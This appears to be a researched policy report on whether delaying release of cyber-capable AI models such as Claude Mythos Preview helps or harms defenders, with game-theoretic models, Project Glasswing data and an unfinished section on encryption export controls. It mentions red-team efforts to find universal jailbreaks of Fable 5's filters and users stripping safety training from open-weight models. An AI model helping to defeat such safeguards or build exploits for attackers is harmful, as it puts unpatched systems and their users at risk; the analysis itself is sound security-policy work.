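# Whether delaying the release of cyber-capable AI models hurts defenders more than attackers

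## What does holding back a model mean, and why is it disputed?

A cyber-capable AI model can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them with little human help. Several models reached that level in 2026, and their developers and the US government began to restrict who could use them. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) that the AI company Anthropic announced on April 7. Anthropic gave access only to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems first.

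Security specialists disagree about whether restrictions like this hurt defenders more than attackers. Critics say they mostly take tools away from defenders, since well-resourced attackers will build, steal or download something equivalent anyway. Supporters say the restrictions give defenders a head start, which they need because repairing software takes much longer than attacking it.

### From a flaw to an attack or a repair

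A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Vulnerabilities range from easy to use to nearly useless. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe one that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to decode video. FFmpeg numbers the pieces of each video frame and reserves one number to mean "no piece here yet". Ordinary frames have only a handful of pieces, but a frame deliberately built with more than 65,000 reaches the reserved number, which makes FFmpeg write to memory it should not touch and crash. The flaw had been there for 16 years, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

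Much of the skill lies in that last step. Someone who has found a vulnerability can usually produce a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw is real, often by crashing the program. An exploit is code or a procedure that goes further and uses the vulnerability to attack a system, for instance to run the attacker's own commands. On well-protected software, one vulnerability is seldom enough. An attacker may need to chain two together, using one to learn where the operating system keeps its data in memory and the other to change that data.

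Defenders who discover a flaw confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is and tell the software's maker, who writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. By convention, the finder keeps the flaw private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. Until a fix exists, the flaw is called a zero-day. Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and each system stays vulnerable until somebody installs the patch. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public descriptions of old, already patched flaws in Linux, the software that runs most servers. In one case, the model built a working exploit in under a day for less than $2,000. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks for each flaw.

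Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these abilities. According to Carlini and colleagues, they came from general gains in coding, reasoning and working alone, and the same gains made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. Defenders also use exploits, because a security team with thousands of reports to sort needs to know which flaws are dangerous. When the model found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, only the attempt to exploit it showed that a standard protection did not apply there. Someone reading the code might have assumed that the protection made the flaw harmless.

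A model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them do not always advance together, though. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws, but it turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. An outside analysis, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen tests and reached a similar conclusion. It put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, mostly on tests of writing exploits, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI could not tell whether the model was much better at finding flaws, because partners reported far more of them but Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search.

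Attackers who might use these skills include states, criminal groups and novices. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as states whose attacks have threatened infrastructure. State services have money and expert staff, and some can build or steal what they lack. Criminal groups want ransom or payment data and care about cost. Novices could do little until recently because the work took years to learn. That barrier is lower now. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit.

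Defenders are just as varied. Software makers can repair their own products. Open-source maintainers, often volunteers, look after code that much of the industry depends on. Operators such as hospitals, banks and water utilities mostly run software that other people wrote, so their job is to install patches, configure systems sensibly and notice intruders. Security firms and independent researchers look for flaws in everyone's software. A model that finds flaws helps these groups in very different ways, and a hospital with three IT staff may not benefit directly.

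### What a developer can hold back, and from whom

People use "holding back" for several policies. Under a total hold, nobody outside the developer gets the model, including defenders. Under defender-first release, chosen defenders get it for a period before the public does. Public release gives everyone access at the same time, with or without safeguards. Safeguards are training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from helping attackers.

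One model can fall under two of these at once. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced two versions of the same model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems watched for requests about cybersecurity and a few other subjects, and when they detected one, an older, weaker model answered instead. Anthropic had set these filters cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. In Anthropic's own tests, which involved no attempts to get around the filters, Fable 5 made no progress on attack tasks. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards whatever the request, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity filters lifted. Security engineers outside that group could therefore use a very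 good programming assistant, but they still had no access to its best security skills.

| Policy | Who can use the model's security skills | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total hold | The developer only | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while the June suspension lasted |
| Defender-first release | Defenders whom the developer has chosen | Mythos Preview from April, Mythos 5 from June |
| Public release with safeguards | Anyone, as far as the filters allow | Fable 5 |
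| Public release without safeguards | Anyone, attackers included | Open-weight models after users strip out the safety training |

Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so its developer can neither monitor it nor take it back. The developer of a closed model can change policy later, as Anthropic did in October 2026 when it began letting security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer filters.

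The government can add its own delay. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which federal agencies may examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, so even the defenders chosen for early access wait during that review.

Delaying training is different from delaying release, but news reports have confused the two. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage of building it, from November to January. He said the delay was for better protection against theft of the model's files and better alignment, roughly how reliably the model behaves as intended. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude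 model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) pointed out that this did not affect models already on sale. In the same essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted those words but treated all of these measures as a six-week delay to one release.

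Delaying a model's release affects defenders differently from delaying its training. If a developer trains a model and then withholds it, somebody may steal it while defenders go without. If the developer delays training, nobody can use or steal that model yet, but rivals continue developing theirs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down rather than stopping completely, partly because a full stop might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The dispute over defenders is mainly about delaying release.

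### The argument that delay disarms defenders

Stripped down, the critics' case has three premises.

1. Strong attackers get equivalent capability anyway.
2. Defenders depend on the models that developers release to them.
3. Defenders gain more from access than attackers do.

If all three hold, withholding a model widens the capability gap in the attackers' favour. The capability gap is the difference, at a given moment, between the AI capability defenders can use and the capability attackers can use.

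Joshua Saxe, a longtime security practitioner, has made this argument at the greatest length. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us...*, Saxe (2026) notes that open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. Attackers can remove the safety training from open-weight models and add training of their own. He also doubts that serious attackers would rely on a closed model whose developer is watching for them.

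The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours market-based access to AI, reaches the same conclusion from a test by the security start-up Aisle. Aisle gave eight cheap open-weight models the relevant code from FreeBSD, and R Street reports that all eight spotted the flaw Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole operating system, and it is a different task from writing the exploit. R Street itself cites a broader test on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, against 66.6% for the best model Anthropic then sold to the public.

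Aisle also employs another prominent critic, Jaya Baloo, its chief operating officer and security chief. The firm sells AI tools for repairing vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the question, and its test and her opinion are not independent of each other. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, an interview from June 2026, she made her main argument, which does not rest on the test. She said that policymakers wrongly picture attackers and defenders starting on equal terms, when defenders are always short of time, people and tools, and budgets and purchasing rules hardly constrain attackers. She argues that restrictions hurt small firms and public bodies most, because they cannot make up for a missing AI tool with staff as large companies can. She compares the present restrictions with the 1990s export controls on encryption, which in her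 view mainly delayed defenders.

The first two premises are in some tension. If open-weight models are nearly as good, defenders can download them too, and Baloo says they should. The critics therefore need a reason why these substitutes serve attackers better before they can conclude that defenders lose more. Saxe's work suggests two reasons. Attackers can privately retrain an open model for attacks, which makes it more useful to them than a closed one. Also, many of the best open models are Chinese, which makes them risky to run on a Western company's servers, while criminals don't have that worry.

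R Street supports the claim that defenders gain more with the example of a bank and an attacker that have the same AI system. The bank can run the system continuously on its own source code and fix the flaws it finds. Once it has fixed a flaw everywhere, that flaw is gone for good, and the attacker can use only the flaws the bank has missed. Saxe adds that defenders far outnumber attackers and have more computing power in total, and that software makers can check their code before anyone else sees it.

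Saxe gives a second, more surprising reason in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. He starts from the view that defenders were already losing, since hired testers who try to break into a company nearly always succeed. Attackers are therefore not short of zero-days, and giving them more changes little. If a shortage had been holding them back, he argues, AI would by now have caused a visible surge in breaches. But he was writing in June 2026, when the public had barely had access to models of this class, so the lack of a surge is evidence about weaker models. His argument also limits how much defenders can gain from finding more zero-days. Saxe sees much of the benefit to defenders in fixing ordinary neglect, such as missing two-step logins, outdated software and accounts with too many privileges. He says that doing this for thousands of organisations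 takes a lot of invention, and he wants students, hobbyists and junior engineers to have the best models because nobody knows in advance who will work out how.

The most important of the three premises is the one about who gains more from release. Even if strong attackers can match any model, releasing it still helps weak attackers who could not, so a critic of holding back has to show that the benefit to defenders outweighs this. Someone who is sure that defenders gain more could favour release even if states had no substitute for the model.

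Researchers who favour "differential access", which means shaping access to give defenders the advantage, call the danger the critics describe an "offensive overhang". It arises when leading states and a few AI projects develop increasingly capable models while most defenders cannot use anything comparable. Nothing may happen for a time, but if one of those projects uses its model to attack, or someone steals it, defenders face a capability they have never worked with, used against systems they never had the chance to check. The longer the restriction has lasted, the bigger the shock. These researchers would still deny access to the most dangerous models by default, but would make sure that some carefully vetted defenders get it.

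The critics' most public statement was an open letter in June 2026, after a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Alex Stamos, chief product officer at Corridor and a former security chief of Facebook, led it. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the letter, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order. It had over 40 signatories on the first evening and roughly a hundred soon after, including Katie Moussouris of Luta Security and Joe Levy of Sophos. They wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own older models and the Chinese Kimi 2.7, could do what had alarmed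 officials.

The signatories were defending access to Fable 5, a narrower position than the headlines suggested. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Stamos said the White House seemed worried about Fable 5's ability to produce proofs of concept. He said only the Mythos models could turn those into complete, autonomous attacks, and only vetted partners had access to them before the order. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* relays a report that some signatories had spent April warning about Mythos. They may have thought Mythos was too dangerous for general sale while still wanting Fable 5 back.

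### The reply

Supporters of delay have three premises of their own.

1. Fixes take longer than attacks.
2. Most attackers are not elite states.
3. Delay gives defenders time to absorb fixes before cheap attack tools spread.

Anthropic gave this reasoning in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the programme. The company predicted that similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and presented the project as an urgent attempt to use them for defence first. Like Saxe, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect language models to favour defenders in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, older tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. But they worry about the period before then, when attackers could have the advantage "if frontier labs aren’t careful about how they release these models".

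By the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a few weeks into the project, the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and checking, reporting and patching them had become the slow part of the work. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, 75 had a patch. Anthropic acknowledges that the count came early in the 90-day window and probably missed some fixes, but some maintainers had also asked the company to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found the small number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of publishing details. It is reasonable to want outside checks, because Anthropic chooses who gets the model, sells it and supplies most of the figures.

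The clearest statement of the premise about ordinary attackers comes from an opponent of restriction. Asked by her interviewer for the best case for restriction, Baloo said the concern is that more people will be able to do sophisticated damage once a model makes years of expertise available to anyone who can question it. Elite state operators are not the concern, because they already have advanced capabilities. She said controls will not stop the most determined attackers but can still raise attackers' costs, slow the spread of capabilities and reduce how many actors can quickly turn a newly discovered technique into a weapon. She compared this to export controls on advanced hardware, which leak but may be worth having for the time they gain. Anyone who makes this case for delay concedes much of the critics' premise about strong attackers but does not see them as the main problem.

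Holding back a model helps only if the catch-up time, meaning how long others take to match a withheld frontier model, is long enough. In May 2026 Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months. So Anthropic was proposing to keep the capability from attackers only temporarily. It was betting that a few months of early access would let the makers of the most widely used software fix enough flaws, and get enough patches installed, to make a difference.

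### Where the disagreement lies

All six premises are at least partly empirical. People can measure, or at least estimate, how quickly other developers and thieves match a withheld model, and how many attackers could not attack at all without it. They can also estimate how long a patch takes to reach a hospital's servers, and how much faster it gets there when the software's maker has had the model early. Some of the answers have changed within 2026. They will also differ between groups, so "defenders gain more" could be true of a large software company but false of a town council.

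Even perfect data would not settle the whole dispute. If a restriction spares small organisations a wave of amateur attacks but leaves them without good tools for half a year, someone still has to weigh that protection against the delay. The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Saxe accepts that locking down a frontier model may one day be right, and says he will admit it when the evidence points that way, but he wants openness until then. Anthropic wants strong safeguards in place before general release.

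People in this dispute are often discussing different policies. The open letter objected to what amounted to a total hold on a model that already had safeguards. R Street criticises defender-first release for the people it leaves out. Anthropic defends defender-first release as a stage on the way to public release, but that defence does not apply to a total hold. A model that stays inside its developer gives nobody new fixes unless the developer looks for flaws itself and reports what it finds. Defenders could use the delay to prepare with older models, but that is a weaker benefit than the one Anthropic claims for Glasswing.

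Even Saxe wants controls on closed models. He favours wide access combined with monitoring, detection of abuse and a rapid response to it, which sounds much like the general release that Anthropic says it is working towards. They disagree about the filters. Saxe objects specifically to passing security questions to a weaker model, as Fable 5 did, because it takes the best tool away from every defender who has not been vetted. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to let the public use a model of this class. A month later, it judged that filters of the kind Saxe objects to were good enough to allow public use.

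## When does a delay help defenders in theory, and when does it hurt them?

Both sides of the dispute describe a race between exploits and patches, in which a new AI model speeds up whoever has it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats this race as a mathematical game to work out when a developer should release a new model, and to whom. In its results, defenders usually do best if they get the model some months before attackers. But the game assumes that attackers wait for the release, and critics of delay say that serious attackers won't wait.

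### How the game works

The players are an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer has a new model that is better than the one everybody already uses. It moves first, committing to keep the new model from the attacker for a set number of rounds. A round is seven days, and the game lasts 48 rounds, or about eleven months. Zero rounds means public release, and any other number means defender-first release. The developer can also choose a total hold, which leaves both sides on the old model until the game ends. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond as well as they can.

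The attacker and the defender then compete over one, two or three vulnerabilities. The attacker has to discover a vulnerability and write an exploit for it, and can then attack in every remaining round. The defender has to discover the vulnerability, write a patch, test it and ship it. Each player attempts one step per round. A step succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the player's AI model, and a player who fails can try again in the next round. Shipping always succeeds, but it also gives the attacker a shortcut, because the attacker can compare the patched software with the old version and build an exploit from the differences.

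After that, users still have to install the patch. In the game, the share of systems that have it grows by about 0.11 per round:

coverage = 0.11 × rounds since shipping, up to a maximum of 1

Landolt and colleagues estimate that full patch coverage takes about nine weeks, based on the security firm Edgescan's figure of about 63 days for the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector. An attack does one unit of damage when nobody has installed the patch and half a unit when half the systems have it. An attacker whose exploit is ready on the day the patch ships can still do about five units of damage before coverage is complete.

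The defender's welfare is the damage counted as a negative number, minus a small cost for each action. The developer wants that welfare to be high but also loses something by waiting:

developer's payoff = defender's welfare − 0.05 × rounds withheld

Landolt and colleagues solved the game backwards, first finding the best moves in the last round, then using those to find the best moves in the round before, and so on to the start. They repeated this for every possible delay and picked the delay with the highest payoff.

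Nobody has measured how often a model completes each step within a week, so the researchers used a panel of five AI expert personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each persona read benchmark results and the developers' documentation, then estimated the rates for five models. The table gives the averages for the two most recent models.

| Chance of success per round | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
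|---|---|---|
| Discover a vulnerability (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Build an exploit from a shipped patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The defender's steps succeed more often than the attacker's, but the defender has more of them. The chance of writing an exploit nearly doubles from one model to the other, while the chance of writing a patch rises by less than a third. The larger rise for exploits fits Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of the trend on tests of writing exploits.

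### A lead helps more than a better model

Landolt and colleagues first gave both sides the same model and upgraded them together, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Both sides became much faster, and attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare hardly changed, from -13.79 to -13.22. Either value is roughly the damage from thirteen weeks of attacks on an unpatched flaw.

The researchers call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. In idw's *Running with the Red Queen* (2026), a press release from the German research centre CISPA, Landolt says that if attackers find flaws faster than users update, a software maker loses whether or not it releases a patch.

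The defender did much better when it had Mythos Preview and the attacker still had Opus 4.6. Its welfare rose to -9.47, and attack frequency fell to 0.26. In this game, the defender's welfare depends on the capability gap and hardly at all on how capable the model is when both sides have the same one.

With two vulnerabilities, the best delay for the developer was 24 rounds, or 168 days. That delay secured 3.48 of the 3.75 welfare points the defender gained from the lead. Holding the model back for the other 24 rounds could add only about 0.27, and the developer would lose 1.2. With one vulnerability, about 12 rounds was enough.

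To see how much the panel's uncertainty mattered, the researchers solved the one-vulnerability game again 150 times for each of four model upgrades, drawing the rates at random from around the panel's estimates. Defender-first release was the best choice in 80 to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade. The share was highest for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and lowest for the smaller step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where the average gain was modest and at least a tenth of the draws showed no gain.

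### The race in four cases

The rates also imply that an attacker with Mythos Preview will, on average, finish before a defender with the same model. A step that succeeds with probability *p* in each round takes 1/*p* rounds on average, so the average time for a sequence is the sum of these values over its steps. The attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 rounds to have an exploit ready. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 = 9.2 rounds to discover the flaw and write and test a patch, plus one round to ship it, for a total of 10.2.

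| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready after | Patch shipped after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 rounds | 13.2 rounds | Attacker, by 1.5 |
| Both | 7.1 rounds | 10.2 rounds | Attacker, by 3.1 |
| Defender only | 11.7 rounds | 10.2 rounds | Defender, by 1.5 |
| Attacker only | 7.1 rounds | 13.2 rounds | Attacker, by 6.1 |

The "attacker only" row is this report's own calculation, using Landolt and colleagues' rates. In their game, the attacker never gets the new model before the defender. The row represents the critics' case, in which a state has built or stolen something equivalent while defenders are still waiting.

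When both sides switch to the new model, the attacker saves 4.6 rounds and the defender only 3.0, so the attacker's lead doubles. The defender's welfare doesn't fall in proportion, because the patch also arrives three weeks earlier and installation can start sooner. The patch arrives before the exploit only when the defender alone has the new model, and even then it leads by about ten days, while the rollout takes nine weeks. These are averages, and individual races vary widely. A lucky attacker with the old model could have an exploit after two rounds.

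Suppose the attacker gets the capability whatever the developer does. Under a total hold, the defender keeps the old model and the attacker is about six weeks ahead. Public release cuts that lead to three weeks. Defender-first release does the same for the defenders it includes, though they no longer have a head start. Defenders outside the programme stay six weeks behind until it ends. A total hold is therefore the worst policy against such an attacker, and the critics' objection to defender-first release is mainly about the defenders it excludes.

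If the attacker does have to wait, a total hold looks better than public release, because it keeps the attacker's lead at a week and a half instead of letting it grow to three weeks. This gives some support for delaying release to counter criminals and novices who cannot build or steal a model. But defender-first release does better still, because it speeds up the defender without speeding up the attacker. Defenders who get early access are better off than under a total hold whether or not the attacker has to wait, provided that giving more organisations the model does not lead to a leak or theft.

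### Attackers who do not wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes attackers who look for a substitute while the developer withholds its model. They might build one, steal the model's files, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign model. Defenders who lack access also look for substitutes. Commey mostly compares tightly controlled access with releasing a model's files for anyone to download, so "release" in the paper is a bigger step than selling access that the developer can monitor.

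Commey shows that a restriction can give skilled attackers more time with the capability than defenders, but only if the attackers find substitutes faster. Critics therefore have to show that attackers will catch up sooner than the defenders who were shut out, not just that they will catch up.

Even chosen defenders benefit from a head start only if they get their protection in place before the attacker finds a substitute and before the public release. If each of these times is random with a constant rate, the chance of that is

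*P* = *d* / (*d* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *s*) × *t*))

where *d* is how many times a year defenders would complete a deployment at their average speed, *s* is the same rate for attackers finding a substitute, and *t* is the length of the head start in years. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year head start then works 11% of the time, and even an endless one would work only one time in nine.

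The paper's baseline values are just under five months for defenders and a little over a year for attackers. With these values, the formula gives about 70% for the same one-year head start. For a 168-day delay, with defenders at the same speed and attackers catching up after six months on average, it gives about 49%. Six months is the short end of what Anthropic's researchers forecast for Mythos Preview. None of these rates is a measurement, but the formula shows that people would need to measure the speed of both sides, as well as the length of a delay, to judge its effect.

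Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Restricting release then deprives defenders without limiting the state. Restriction can still be right if release would enable enough harm by others, such as opportunistic attackers, who have few substitutes. At the baseline rates, about 61% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute within a year without release. Release would therefore add 39% of the capability for the average skilled attacker, 50% for the average defender and nearly 100% for an opportunist.

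Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Tightly controlled access was the best policy in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. The exact shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the odds that a policy is right. The increase is more informative, and suggests that the number of unskilled attackers matters a great deal to the case for delay.

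### Where the numbers are weak

One language model plays all five personas in the game's AI panel, so they probably make the same mistakes. The spread between their answers is the only uncertainty included in the 80 to 95% result, and it may be much too small.

Some of the rates also look slow. The panel gave Mythos Preview a 0.29 chance per round of building an exploit from a shipped patch, so it would take about 24 days on average. In Carlini and colleagues' test on patched Linux flaws, the model once needed less than a day. If AI completed every step at the first attempt, the attacker in this game would need two rounds and the defender four. The nine-week rollout would then matter far more than who had the better model. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates, they found that the rates for writing and testing patches affected the defender's welfare most. They also found that building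 exploits from shipped patches stops being useful to the attacker once coverage grows by about 0.45 a round, which would protect everyone in a little over two weeks.

The penalty for delay is also an assumption. The researchers tried a range of penalties and chose one at which the best delay is neither zero nor the full length of the game. A higher penalty makes the best delay shorter. For Mythos Preview, some head start beat public release at every penalty they examined, but the 168 days should not be taken as a recommendation, and the researchers say their method cannot give a precise duration.

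The game leaves out two features of the real dispute. It has no rival developers, so nobody can release an equivalent model during the delay. If somebody did, the defender's lead would end early while the developer continued to bear the cost of the delay. The game also has no safeguards on public release. A release with filters like those of Fable 5 falls somewhere between a delay and the game's public release, because attackers who can't get past the filters and defenders without special access both stay on the old model.

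All defenders in the game are also alike and install patches at the same speed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes organisations far from this average, with old custom-built code and slow approval for every patch. It also predicts that AI will let attackers prepare several exploits for the same target, so that one patch no longer stops the attack. Such an organisation could gain little from a 168-day head start, even if its suppliers used the time well.

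The game's limit of three vulnerabilities may matter even more, because the defender never has so many reports that useful ones get lost. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) simulated 260 connected systems in which AI made finding vulnerabilities up to ten times faster. Once usable reports arrived faster than staff could handle them, the backlog grew quickly, and the overloaded team also became worse at picking out the dangerous flaws. With discovery eight times faster, doubling repair capacity reduced risk more than weakening the links between systems by 60%.

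In Faghani's model, a flaw adds to the risk only after somebody has discovered it, so faster discovery raises the risk almost by construction. In reality, attackers may already know of a flaw that defenders have missed, and a flaw that a software maker has found and kept private doesn't help attackers unless they find it too. The model's result is therefore a more convincing warning about public release, when attackers can search the same code with the same AI model, than about giving only defenders a better flaw-finder without more people to make repairs.

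Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reach a result close to the Red Queen's race by a different route. In their model, a flaw that stays open attracts attackers, who attract more attackers. The expected number of attacks stays finite only if

attacker growth < discovery rate, and attacker growth < patching capacity − arrival of new flaws

If either condition fails, a few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attacks that the average has no limit. In one example, AI improved attack and defence by the same factor, but only patching kept up. Discovery didn't, and the average became unlimited. In another version, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, so the average can't grow without limit. Equal gains can therefore hurt defenders, but how badly depends on how long attackers keep targeting a flaw.

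In their model, a defender dividing a fixed budget between finding and patching flaws does best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity. Early access to an AI model that is mainly good at finding flaws therefore helps most where finding them was the slow part.

### Advantages that the game leaves out

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do. Several of these arguments would change the game's result, because it depends mostly on the defender having more steps to complete.

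Real attackers often have to complete more steps than the game gives them. Lohn points out that they usually have to get through several layers of defence, such as getting past a firewall, installing software without setting off the antivirus and taking out data without looking suspicious. Meanwhile, defenders can watch their own networks. They can also run large models on their own machines, which an attacker inside someone else's network can't easily do without being noticed. If an attacker with Mythos Preview had to complete one more step, as hard as discovering a vulnerability, the average time would rise from 7.1 to 10.3 rounds, and the attacker would lose its lead over a defender with the same model. Public release would then look much less dangerous than it does in the game.

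Other asymmetries also slow defenders down. Systems have to keep running, so a hospital can't install a patch that might crash its equipment. Large organisations need approval for purchases, updates and even wiping an infected computer. Lohn argues that faster technology helps attackers more when approval is the slow part. AI might reduce the delay by testing patches more thoroughly and making people more willing to install them, but in the game, patches are installed at the same speed whichever AI model the defender has.

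Attackers also choose whom to attack and when. In the game, damage falls in line with average coverage, as if attackers hit systems at random. If they look for unpatched systems instead, 90% coverage does not protect the remaining 10%. But Lohn notes that defenders far outnumber attackers and share what they learn, so an attack that one defender detects can soon stop working against the rest. If AI experts became widely available, small organisations might even be harder to attack than large ones, because they have less to defend.

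How much a lead helps defenders depends on how many flaws there are to find. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that fixes a million flaws and a weak offensive AI that knows only a thousand. If both draw from an enormous pool, the attacker may well know a flaw that the defender hasn't fixed, and can get in despite having the worse model. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does and more, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. Defender-first release works best in this second case. The game comes close to assuming this case, since both sides compete over the same few flaws.

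A lead can also matter little because the weaker model is good enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that when performance in a field approaches a ceiling, the leader has hardly any advantage left, and safety depends on whether the technology naturally favours attack or defence. For software, this would mean that early access to Mythos Preview gives a head start only on flaws that Opus 4.6 could not already find and exploit.

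Even when attackers and defenders have access to the same model, cost could also limit defenders more. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the US security think tank CNAS, warns that the best AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computing. Defenders may not be able to afford to run them on everything they own, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising part. This is a problem for the bank in R Street's example, which searches all its code continuously. It matters less for a software maker, which can fix one program on behalf of millions of users.

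In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They found that AI had so far helped more with attack than with defence, and that few organisations were using it to sort and repair vulnerabilities. They still recommended giving defenders early access, so one can support early access without accepting the critics' premise that defenders gain more than attackers from a model everybody has.

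### Early evidence from Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing offers a partial test, because for some months its partners had Mythos Preview and other firms did not. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the large US companies in the programme with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. This roughly compares the "defender only" case with the "nobody" case, although the Chinese firms had other AI models. The companies with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting level of 1.4%. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already using when the flaws became public.

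That is weaker support for a head start than it appears, because the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share exploited halves without any reduction in attacks. The result does show that attackers had not found most of the extra flaws, and that publishing them did not lead to a surge in attacks. It doesn't confirm the game's prediction that a lead makes attacks less frequent. The fixes may prevent later attacks, once attackers have models of the same class, but Mosk's data cannot show that yet. The data also record when software makers fixed their products, not when users installed the patches.

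## What have other limits on security tools and knowledge done?

Project Glasswing is only months old, so both sides also argue from older restrictions. Critics of delay cite the US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, later controls on hacking tools, and the alarm over free attack software. Supporters can point to coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before the public. These cases differ mainly in who had to wait. Export controls mostly held up ordinary defenders, whereas coordinated disclosure gives the software maker time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it.

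### Export controls on encryption

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the right key. When American companies began to sell it widely, the US government restricted exports by treating encryption products as munitions, as New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* recounts. Firms could sell strong encryption at home but usually had to shorten the keys for foreign customers. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. Export versions of web browsers typically had 40-bit keys, while domestic ones had 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days.

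The US government controlled encryption so that it could go on reading foreign communications, not to give defenders a lead over attackers. According to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of US encryption policy, the controls were already failing to stop the spread of encryption in the early 1990s. Pretty Good Privacy, a free program with 128-bit keys, was soon available around the world, and foreign states had their own cryptographers.

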